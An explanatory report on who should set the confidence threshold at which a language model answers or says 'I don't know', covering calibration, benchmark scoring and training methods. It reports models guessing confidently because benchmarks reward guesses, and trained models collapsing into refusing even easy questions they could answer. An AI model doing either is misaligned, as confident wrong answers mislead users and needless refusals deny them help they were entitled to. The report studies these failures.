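# Who should control when a language model answers and when it says "I don't know": developers, operators or end users

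## What the answer-or-abstain threshold is and who could set it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, answers most factual questions people ask it, and some of its answers are false. It can also decline to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. Every such system has a threshold, explicit or implicit, for how confident the model must be before it answers. The company that trains the model could set this threshold, or leave it to the businesses that build products on the model or to the people who ask the questions. These groups will often disagree about where to set it, because a wrong answer harms them to different degrees.

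Suppose somebody asks a model when Microsoft ended support for Windows XP, and the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right. In a pub quiz, a wrong date and a blank both score zero, so the team should write the date down. Suppose instead that an employee asks the company help desk, because an old machine in the warehouse still runs XP. If the date is wrong, the employee plans around it, and a technician who could have supplied the right one in two minutes spends an afternoon undoing the result. A lawyer may also need the date, for a brief arguing that a firm left its computers unprotected. An error in the brief can damage the client's case, while checking the date takes a few minutes.

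The model and its 70% confidence are the same in each case. For the help desk, *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) assigns costs to the outcomes of software that routes support tickets to teams: 0 for a correct route, 1 for handing the ticket to a person and 5 for a wrong route. At 70% confidence, automatic routing costs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for handing the ticket to a person, so the software should abstain. Gupta calls these costs illustrative and leaves each organisation to estimate its own.

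### Coverage, error rate and calibration

*Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts hedged answers and refusals of harmful requests as abstention, along with "I don't know". Its formal model has separate cut-offs for whether the question is answerable, confidence in the answer, and the answer's fit with human values. The threshold discussed here is the confidence cut-off, and "abstention" will mean declining to give a substantive answer because it may be wrong.

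Confidence is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that an answer is correct. Software can compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, from the agreement among several sampled answers, or with a second predictor trained to spot errors. A system is well calibrated if these estimates match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. In one of Gupta's tests, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini was poorly calibrated. It reported a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket but was right on 46% of them. Gupta then recalibrated the scores against known outcomes, and every ticket came out at 0.480. That is much closer to the model's actual accuracy, but a score that is the same for every ticket doesn't help in choosing which ones to withhold. A useful threshold needs confidence scores that are well calibrated and that rank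 right answers above wrong ones.

Two quantities describe a threshold's effect. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer. The error rate, which technical papers call "risk", is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a made-up pair of models to show that judging a system takes both. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all questions, the first therefore answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% wrongly, and the second answers 72% correctly and 8% wrongly. These figures don't show which model is better at judging when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

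The risk-coverage curve makes that comparison possible by plotting coverage on the horizontal axis and the error rate among answered questions on the vertical axis. At the far right, the threshold is zero and the model answers every question. Raising the threshold moves the system left along the curve and, if the confidence scores are informative, lowers the error rate. A simple statistical classifier in Gupta's study misrouted 15.3% of tickets when it routed all of them. With a threshold of 0.60, it misrouted 3.5% of all tickets. The reported costs imply that about 30% went to a person, which puts the error rate among routed tickets near 5%. Withholding answers at random would have produced a flat line, because coverage would have fallen without changing the error rate.

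A better model or a better confidence estimate lowers the error rate for any given share of questions answered. The threshold only sets that share, and the best setting depends on how harmful errors are.

### How the cost of an error fixes the threshold

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, abstention 0, and let an error cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the probability of being correct is p, the expected score from answering is

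p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying through by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer exactly when its confidence exceeds t, and choosing either the penalty or the threshold determines the other. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the underlying rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it.

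| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of a 70% answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pub quiz) | 0 | +0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.8 (help desk, at Gupta's costs) | 4 | −0.5 | Abstain |
| 0.9 (legal brief, say) | 9 | −2.0 | Abstain |

The help-desk row follows from Gupta's costs if handing over to a person counts as zero, so that a correct route gains 1 and a wrong one loses 4. The row for 0.75 differs from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which gives a penalty of 2 for that threshold. This contradicts the paper's own formula, under which a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. The version published in *Nature* the following April gives the penalty as 3.

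The threshold is sensitive to the costs used to calculate it. Gupta also tried 16 combinations, with the cost of human handling between 0.5 and 2 and the cost of a misroute between 2 and 20. The break-even confidence ranged from 0, where a misroute costs no more than human handling, to 0.975. Two help desks with the same software could reasonably set thresholds at opposite ends of that range.

The rule is easy to misapply to averages. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), answering a batch of questions beats silence overall only if the share of correct answers among those given exceeds t. A system can meet that condition and still answer too much. Gupta's classifier was right on about 85% of tickets when it routed everything, above the 0.80 break-even, and the cost was lower than for handing everything over (0.763 per ticket against 1). Yet withholding the doubtful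 tickets cut the cost to 0.472. The cut-off with the lowest cost in the trial was a score of 0.60, though the break-even probability is 0.80, so the classifier must have been right on more than 80% of the tickets that scored between the two. Its scores were too low, and using the formula's 0.80 as the cut-off would have raised the cost.

The rule also treats all errors as equally bad and leaves out hedged answers, such as "probably April, but check". This simplifies real use considerably, but it still isolates the choice somebody has to make about where to set the threshold.

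### Why models guess by default

When nobody sets the threshold deliberately, the way developers test models tends to determine it. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, award a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. The penalty for a wrong answer is zero and so is the threshold, as in the pub quiz, so even a poor guess never scores worse than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a stranger's birthday, where a guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none.

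Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) checked ten influential benchmarks in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the earlier paper. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but its ten-point scale may still score an honest "I don't know" at 3 or 4 and a fair answer containing a fabrication at 5 or 6.

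Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how the scoring rule can change a ranking. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, gives it about −56 to GPT-5-mini's −5. When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate (21.8% to 20.2%), so its earlier deficit had come from abstaining.

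Scoring models only on accuracy also discourages developers from adopting methods that reduce wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on four frontier models, in which the model generates two answers, judges whether they agree, and abstains if they do not. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's model, fell in accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Accuracy also fell and the penalized score rose for the other three models.

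That establishes the incentive to guess, but it is harder to say how much of any given model's guessing comes from it. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions, which is evidence that a developer can resist the incentive. Developers have been slower to specify a numerical threshold. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer satisfies that ranking, so the ranking is equally compatible with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.99.

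### Three parties, four arrangements

In this report, the developer is the organisation that trains the model, the operator is the company or body that builds a product or service on it, and the end user is the person who asks the question and reads the answer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its model, and end users. OpenAI has a similar order of authority but calls operators "developers", and a common legal term for them is "deployer".

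The rule needs two inputs, p and t, and no single party is well placed to supply both. A developer can test its model on thousands of questions with known answers and measure how often it is right when it reports 70% confidence, but it can't see whether a question about Windows XP comes from a quiz team or a law firm. The operator knows what the product is for, whether a technician is available to take over, and roughly how much harm a mistake would do. The user knows the stakes of the particular question, which may be far from typical for the product, but usually can't tell whether the model's confidence is reliable on that topic. Users also seldom tell the model what the stakes are, and Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely put a confidence threshold in their prompts.

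Technical work tends to leave open who decides. Wen and colleagues assign the choice to "a system designer". *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for finding the threshold at which a model answers as many questions as possible without exceeding a maximum error rate. That maximum is "user-specified", and the user could be an engineer at a software firm or a patient asking about a drug.

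Abstention training puts the threshold in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An instruction puts it in the text that the model receives with the question. Post-hoc selection keeps it outside the model. Separate software scores the confidence of each finished answer, and a filter withholds those that score too low.

Control over the threshold can take four forms. In the simplest, the developer fixes it for everybody, typically through abstention training, so the quiz team and the law firm get the same threshold. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained this way occupies a single point on the risk-coverage plane, at what they call its native coverage.

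The operator could set the threshold instead, as commercial products already allow. IBM's *Creating knowledge bases*, a guide for companies building agents that answer from their own documents, describes a confidence setting with five levels from "Off" to "Highest". The agent returns "I don't know" when its confidence score is below the chosen level, which is "Low" by default. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers choose a minimum score, and a filter blocks any response that scores lower. Both scores measure how well the customer's documents support an answer, so a faithful summary of an outdated manual can pass even if it is wrong.

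In a third arrangement, the end user sets the threshold, through a control on the screen or a sentence in the prompt. The lawyer could ask for a threshold of 0.9 in the afternoon and none for the quiz that evening.

The last option is delegation within a floor, a minimum threshold that one party sets and the others may raise but not lower. A developer might set 0.5, and a help-desk operator might raise it to 0.8. An employee could then ask for 0.9 but not 0.6. But a floor can block guesses that would do no harm. Under the developer's 0.5, a quiz team would not get an answer that the model was 40% confident in. IBM's setting has no such floor, because an operator may choose "Off", one of its five levels.

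## Estimating what one threshold for everyone costs

A developer who sets one threshold for everybody has to decide whose losses to base it on. An invented example shows how much that choice matters. A perfectly calibrated model is asked 1,000 questions, and its confidence falls into five bands.

| Confidence | Questions | Right if answered | Wrong if answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 | 20 |
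| 0.80 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.60 | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.40 | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Three people each ask the model all 1,000 questions. Each gets 1 point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", but the penalty for a wrong answer differs. A crossword solver loses 1/9 of a point, because a wrong guess can be erased. A student revising for an exam loses 1 point, and a lawyer preparing a brief loses 9. Under the penalty rule, their best thresholds are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively.

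| Threshold | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Solver's score | Student's score | Lawyer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 710 | 290 | 678 | 420 | −1,900 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 630 | 120 | 617 | 510 | −450 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 380 | 20 | 378 | 360 | 200 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 produces 600 more answers, 330 right and 270 wrong. The solver gains 300 points from these and the lawyer loses 2,100. A compromise threshold of 0.5 leaves the solver only 61 points below the ideal setting, but the lawyer is still 450 points worse off than with a model that never answered.

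A threshold above a person's own withholds some answers that the person would have wanted, but the answers that get through are all worth having. As long as the model is calibrated, the person's expected score can't fall below zero, which is the score for silence. A threshold below a person's own lets through answers that do harm on average, and the harm grows with the penalty for an error. If the lawyer lost 99 points for each wrong answer, her score at a threshold of 0.1 would be −28,000.

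The three disagree only about the 600 questions on which the model's confidence is between 0.1 and 0.9. They all want answers to the 400 questions at 0.95. A model with more knowledge would have fewer questions in that middle range, so a common threshold would do less harm.

### Why the scores cannot be added

The penalty rule uses only the ratio between what one person gains from a right answer and loses from a wrong one, so we can't infer from it that a point is worth as much to the solver as to the lawyer. A developer who added up each row and chose the threshold with the highest total, which is 0.9, would be assuming that a point is worth the same to each person.

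Kalai and colleagues describe a second way of scoring that leads to the same decisions. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t, the person's own threshold, so the lawyer gets 0.9 for every "I don't know". But when the three people's scores are added up, each system gives a different winner.

| Threshold | Total with penalties for errors | Total with credit for abstaining |
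|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −802 | 2,130 |
| 0.5 | 677 | 2,265 |
| 0.9 | 938 | 2,040 |

When the scoring changes from penalties to credit for abstaining, the threshold of 0.9 goes from best to worst, though nobody's preferences have changed. With penalties, seven solvers balance one lawyer in the choice between 0.1 and 0.9, and eight outweigh her. With credit for abstaining, one solver is enough to outweigh her, because the solver stands to lose 270 points and the lawyer 210.

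To add the scores properly, the developer would need a common unit, such as money, and a view on how much each person's losses should count. Better measurements of the model wouldn't supply either. The comparison with silence holds on both scales, though. The lawyer does worse than silence at 0.1 and 0.5, while the solver never does.

If each person gets their own threshold, they score 678, 510 and 200, and none of them would do better under any of the shared thresholds. This is the strongest argument for an adjustable threshold, because it doesn't require anybody to weigh the lawyer's losses against the solver's gains. But it assumes that somebody knows how bad an error is for each person.

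### No unstated threshold suits everyone

Kalai and colleagues reached a similar view about benchmarks in their 2025 paper. They wrote that a test would ideally penalize wrong answers according to the harm they are likely to do, but they considered this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the group of users. Their *Nature* version gives examples. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing an elevator's capacity limit, and overstating that limit is worse than making small mistakes while helping a student.

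They also argue that if the question doesn't state the threshold, no single model will be best in general unless it is always right. The three rows of scores above could belong to three models, each the best for one person but not for the other two. If the question states the threshold, one model may be best at every threshold, because it can answer freely for the solver and hold back for the lawyer.

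Their remedy is to state the threshold in the instructions, as some exams state the penalty for a wrong answer. For a benchmark, they accept that the number may be somewhat arbitrary or even random, since the purpose is to grade every model by the same known rule. An arbitrary number is harder to accept in a product, where errors have consequences for people. The argument therefore supports letting the threshold vary, but it doesn't settle who should choose it.

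The model could also infer the stakes from the question, as with the one about elevator capacity. Kalai and colleagues suggest that benchmarks could test whether models judge the severity of errors, though they expect this to be difficult. Inferring the stakes would help less with the Windows XP question, because its wording doesn't indicate them.

### What overconfidence does to the cautious user

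In the example, the model was right 95% of the time when its confidence was 0.95. Chow's original 1970 rule also assumes that the probability of being right is known, but a language model provides only an estimate of it.

Suppose that only 85% of the 400 answers at 0.95 are actually right. At her threshold of 0.9, the lawyer receives 340 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and her score falls from 200 to −200. She would have done better with a model that never answered, even though she chose the correct threshold for how she weighs errors.

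The same 40 extra errors lose the student 80 points and the solver 44 at their own thresholds, compared with the lawyer's 400. When an answer turns out wrong instead of right, a person loses the point they expected plus the penalty. Overconfidence therefore does the most harm to the people with the best reasons for wanting a high threshold.

Raising the threshold further wouldn't restore the lawyer's score, because above 0.95 the model answers nothing and she gets zero. She also gets zero if the developer or operator discovers the problem and recalibrates the model, relabeling those answers as 0.85, because the filter then withholds them all. She avoids the loss but doesn't regain the 200 points.

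*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a general proof that recalibration doesn't change the risk-coverage curve if it keeps the confidence scores in the same order. Such recalibration corrects the numbers on the control, which matters a great deal to someone who takes them literally, but it can't separate good answers from bad ones that had the same score.

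If half of the 400 answers were right 97% of the time and the other half 73%, the average would still be 85%. A more informative score that separated the two halves would let the lawyer accept only the better half and earn 140 points.

### How well calibrated current models are

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions needed exact arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word from a well-known book or something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

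They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% each time gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the expected score for random guessing.

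The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. A second measure in the study, expected calibration error, is closer to what the lawyer needs. It groups answers into ten bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across them. The gap was 6.9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34.4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In the worked example, a gap of 5 points in the top band is enough to eliminate the lawyer's gain, so she could lose it even with Claude Opus 4.6.

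The direction of the gap matters too. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so the lawyer would miss some good answers but wouldn't get extra bad ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions. Nearly all its stated probabilities were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, so moving a threshold between those values would have changed very little.

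Calibration also varied with reasoning effort, which operators can often choose. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low effort and 0.117 at the standard level. An operator who lowers reasoning effort may therefore need to recheck the threshold.

A September 2026 audit by Sánchez, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested more recent models. Sánchez asked one model from each of six companies 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, running each question three times. The model had only the documents it needed in the "clean" condition, and those documents were mixed in with many others in the "buried" condition. The models had to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the audit did not score abstention.

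In the buried condition, the original automatic grader marked 167 answers wrong that included a numerical confidence, and in 120 of them (72%) that confidence was 80 or higher. The grader had rejected some correct answers because of how the models had written them, and a provisional rescoring reduced the share to about 50%. Sánchez asks anyone who quotes either figure to name the scoring and the set of answers it is based on.

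The 72% figure mainly shows how many errors a filter would miss, since a threshold of 0.80 would have stopped only 47 of the 167. It doesn't prove overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated model that reported 90% confidence for every answer would make all of its mistakes at 90%. Testing for overconfidence requires checking how often the confident answers were right.

In the clean condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers, with an average of 98.5, and got 83% right. The lawyer's threshold of 0.9 would have let every answer through, including 21 wrong ones, for a score of −87. She would have done better than with no answers at all only if at least nine of those 21 were grading mistakes.

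Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. With the clean documents, a threshold of 0.9 would have passed 97 answers, five of them wrong, and earned the lawyer 47 points. With the buried documents, it would have passed 81, nine of them wrong, for a score of −9. These numbers are small, and if just one of those nine answers was wrongly marked as an error, the second score would be above zero. Still, they illustrate how the same model with the same threshold can score much lower on a messier set of files. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites earlier work by Kamath and colleagues, who found that a model's raw confidence can be unreliable on questions from an unfamiliar domain. A developer's calibration tests therefore can't replace tests on the operator's own documents.

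Kalai and colleagues found the lawyer's problem in a different form. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 short factual questions and told them how much credit they would get for abstaining. When that credit corresponded to a threshold of 0.75 or 0.9, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this result, because a model that estimated its own accuracy well would have abstained on the ones it was likely to get wrong.

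*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests one possible reason. A high confidence number may reflect how firmly the model will stick to answering more than how likely the answer is to be right. Still, the models in that study had some useful information about their errors, since they abstained more often after a wrong answer than after a right one for every combination of model and dataset.

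### What abstention gives up

A high threshold also withholds answers that would have been right. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) measured how many, using a prompting method called Chain-of-Self-Questioning. The model lists the information it needs, rates its confidence in each piece, and answers only if the average reaches the threshold. Şenol tested 11 models this way on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

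At a threshold of 0.90, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, and the models abstained on about 12%. Şenol found that the same models had answered 68.7% of these withheld questions correctly under ordinary step-by-step prompting. For two variants of the method, the shares were 64.0% and 65.6%.

The questions the method withheld were harder than average, since the models got 86.9% right overall with ordinary prompting. But it withheld about 2.2 right answers for each wrong one, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than 2.2 right answers do good. For every 100 questions withheld, the lawyer would gain about 213 points, while the student would lose 37 and the solver 65.

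Şenol also points out that the thresholds weren't probabilities. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 reduced coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, because the models' ratings clustered. Most of the effect came between 0.80 and 0.90. A student who chose 0.50 because an error and a right answer mattered equally would have mistaken the threshold for a probability.

Abstention seems to have a much smaller downside when the model has no list of options to choose from. Şenol also ran a smaller test with five models and 300 questions that called for short written answers. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 58.8% to 55.6%, and the share answered wrongly fell from 41.2% to 27.4%. The student would gladly accept a net loss of about 3 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 14 wrong ones.

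GPT-5-mini lost even less by abstaining in Kalai and colleagues' test, which also asked for short written answers. When they instructed the model never to abstain, the share of questions it answered rose by 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by less than 6. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right. At that rate, even the crossword solver, who breaks even when 10% of guesses are right, would gain nothing on average from guessing.

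## Testing which controls over the threshold work

Knowing the right threshold is of little use without a way to make the system follow it. The lawyer in the earlier example wants a threshold of 0.9. The developer could train it into the model's weights, the lawyer or the operator could write it into an instruction, or software could check each finished answer and withhold the doubtful ones. Researchers have tried all three methods, mostly on small models and short factual questions. So far, only checking finished answers gives fine control over how often the system answers.

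### Training the threshold into the weights

R-Tuning, an early method, teaches a model to abstain by example. In the version that Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested in *TruthRL*, the model attempts every training question 256 times. If every attempt is wrong, the training label becomes "I don't know". Otherwise it remains the correct answer. This rule sets a very low threshold for answering, since one lucky attempt makes a question count as answerable. After this training, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 19.9% of questions correctly, averaged over four benchmarks, compared with 24.8% after the same kind of training without any "I don't know" labels, so it had probably learned to withhold some answers it knew.

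TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. These payoffs are the same as the student's in the earlier example, so the implied threshold is 0.5, as Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR*.

The method removed many errors with little loss of correct answers. Before training, the Llama model got 32.1% of questions right and 53.1% wrong. After TruthRL, it got 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong, and it abstained on the rest. In a comparison run, Wei and colleagues scored abstentions −1, the same as wrong answers. That model stopped abstaining and got 63.3% wrong.

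An operator who wants a different threshold would need a model trained with a different reward. If abstaining earns r, the break-even probability becomes (1 + r)/2, so a reward of 0.5 should produce a threshold of 0.75. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained separate TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, using three small open models and three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. The table includes the ninth.

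| Reward for abstaining | Threshold it implies | Coverage: Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | Coverage: Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Coverage: Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 51.7% | 79.1% | 38.2% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50.6% | 78.1% | 43.4% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 47.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% |

In the last column coverage moved by 7 points, but in the wrong direction. The model answered more questions when abstaining paid better.

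The error rates make it unlikely that the flat coverage is harmless. It would be harmless if the models were moderately confident about very few questions, because thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 would then let through almost the same answers. But a model that answered only when it was at least 75% likely to be right would be wrong on at most a quarter of its answers. With the reward of 0.5, the models exceeded that error rate in six of the nine combinations, and in the worst, 38.8% of the answers were wrong.

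Zhang and colleagues also tried a finer series of rewards for abstaining on Qwen2.5-7B. At −1, where an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly. Further increases up to 0 produced only small or erratic changes. Raising the implied threshold from 0 to 0.05 therefore changed the model's behaviour far more than raising it from 0.05 to 0.5.

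### Why changing the reward changes so little

The arithmetic of GRPO, the training algorithm behind TruthRL, is probably part of the explanation. GRPO samples several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

That division discards the size of the difference between two rewards. Suppose a group contains four abstentions and one wrong answer. Whether abstaining earns −0.9 or +0.5, the wrong answer gets an adjusted score of −2 and each abstention gets 0.5. The reward for abstaining matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. At a reward of −1, however, an abstention and a wrong answer earn the same, so this group has no differences to learn from. This would account for both the abrupt drop just above −1 and the flat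 stretch after it, although the experiment didn't include a series without the division to isolate the effect.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once answers are so rare that a group contains at most one, every penalty for an error acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold becomes 0.5. Even if a developer had chosen a penalty of 4.5 to get a threshold of 0.82, training would then push the model towards answering questions that it gets right only 50% to 82% of the time.

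Some versions of the algorithm leave out the division, but then the model may stop answering almost entirely. Let a be the model's probability of answering a question. The training signal that adjusts a is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. Reinforcement learning usually includes a second force that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues show that this force shrinks by the same factor, so a model that rarely answers gets almost no push in either direction.

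Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of hard and easy trivia questions. On 500 easy questions held out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to respond, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. The losses on hard questions had lowered the model's general tendency to answer, so it stopped answering easy questions too. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, stayed silent for about 6,000 more and then largely recovered.

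*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a simple way to predict such collapses. The study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school maths, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering scored better on average than abstaining as long as the penalty was below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. In one run with a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering anyway, probably because its accuracy improved before it could learn to abstain on nearly everything. With a penalty of about 9, both runs ended in near-total abstention. The lawyer's threshold corresponds to a penalty of 9, so training this model to use it would have left her with almost no answers.

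Both studies depend on how the intended threshold compares with the model's average accuracy on the training questions. If the threshold is higher, answering everything loses points, and training can make the model answer less overall before it has learned to tell good answers from bad. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with lenient scoring and making it stricter once the model has improved. This kept a model from collapsing on logic problems, where it had to choose between an easy bluff and a verdict it could support, but they didn't test it on abstention.

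TruthRL avoided collapse, and Che and colleagues offer two reasons. Its penalty is already 1, so the slide towards 0.5 changes nothing. Its training questions may also have been easy enough that answering gained points on average. On CRAG, one of the four benchmarks, the untrained Llama model was right on 53% of the questions it answered when it had documents to consult, which fits the second reason. The collapse experiments, by contrast, used mixtures chosen so that answering everything would lose points, and they forced the model to decide in its first word. A model that can phrase a refusal freely might behave differently.

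Changing a threshold in a model's weights requires training the model, which only the developer or an operator with openly released weights can do. On this evidence, they can make the model abstain much more often, but they can't set how often with any precision.

### Stating the threshold in an instruction

Anyone who can write to the model can put a threshold in an instruction and change it in seconds, but getting the model to follow it is difficult.

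In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer a penalty that ranged from 0.1 to 100. Over that range, the best confidence threshold for answering rises from 0.09 to 0.99, but the models' abstention rate hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, they answered nearly everything even when the penalty was high enough that abstaining from almost every question would have been best. Telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

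The models had also stated a confidence for each answer, so the experimenters could apply the rule themselves by discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. This improved the scores of all ten models listed in the results. For penalties of 10 or more, on a scale where answering nothing scores 0, GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 from −0.61 to −0.03. The stated confidence therefore contained information about errors that the models had not used when deciding whether to answer. But all ten still scored below zero because their stated confidence was too high. Enforcing the threshold from outside ensured that it was followed but did not fix the calibration problem that the lawyer met earlier.

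Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. For each maths problem in training, they picked a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty for an error to t/(1 − t). If this had worked, anybody could have set the threshold with a sentence, and one set of weights would have served every setting. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* reports that the model instead abstained about equally often whatever the prompt said. It refused too much even at a threshold of 0, where it should have answered everything, and it still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 1. These were preliminary runs on a single 4-billion-parameter model, so they don't rule out the approach for larger models.

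Other models respond to a stated threshold, though few follow it accurately. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They told each model to choose an answer if it was more than T% confident and otherwise to choose a fifth option, which meant asking a better-informed model. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and all four models abstained more often as T increased.

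The experimenters had measured each model's confidence beforehand, from the probabilities it gave to the answer options, so they could estimate how many points the instructed threshold would have to rise to offset one extra point of confidence. The figure would be 1 for a model that followed the instruction exactly. It was 1.05 for DeepSeek, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.80 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-4o and Qwen therefore gave their own confidence too much weight relative to the threshold, while Gemma gave it too little.

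GPT-4o was also very cautious overall. In the fitted formula, it is equally likely to answer or abstain when the instructed threshold is about 1.80 times its confidence (in percent) minus 97.6. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so GPT-4o would abstain half the time on such questions when told to answer only above 46% confidence. At 100% confidence it gives 82%, so the lawyer who asked for 90% would get more abstentions than answers even on questions that GPT-4o was certain about. Abstention also rose gradually with the instructed threshold. At 80% confidence, the formula puts the chance of abstaining at 20% for a threshold of about 3% and at 80% for a threshold of about 89%.

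The wording of the instruction also mattered. With the instruction used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80. The experimenters generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100. Because they picked the best performer, the result shows that a suitable wording exists but gives little evidence of how well an ordinary user's wording would work.

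In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) report even larger differences between models. They told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain and gave them questions from PopQA, many of which are about obscure facts. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%. An operator who switched models but kept the same prompt could therefore change the threshold drastically without meaning to.

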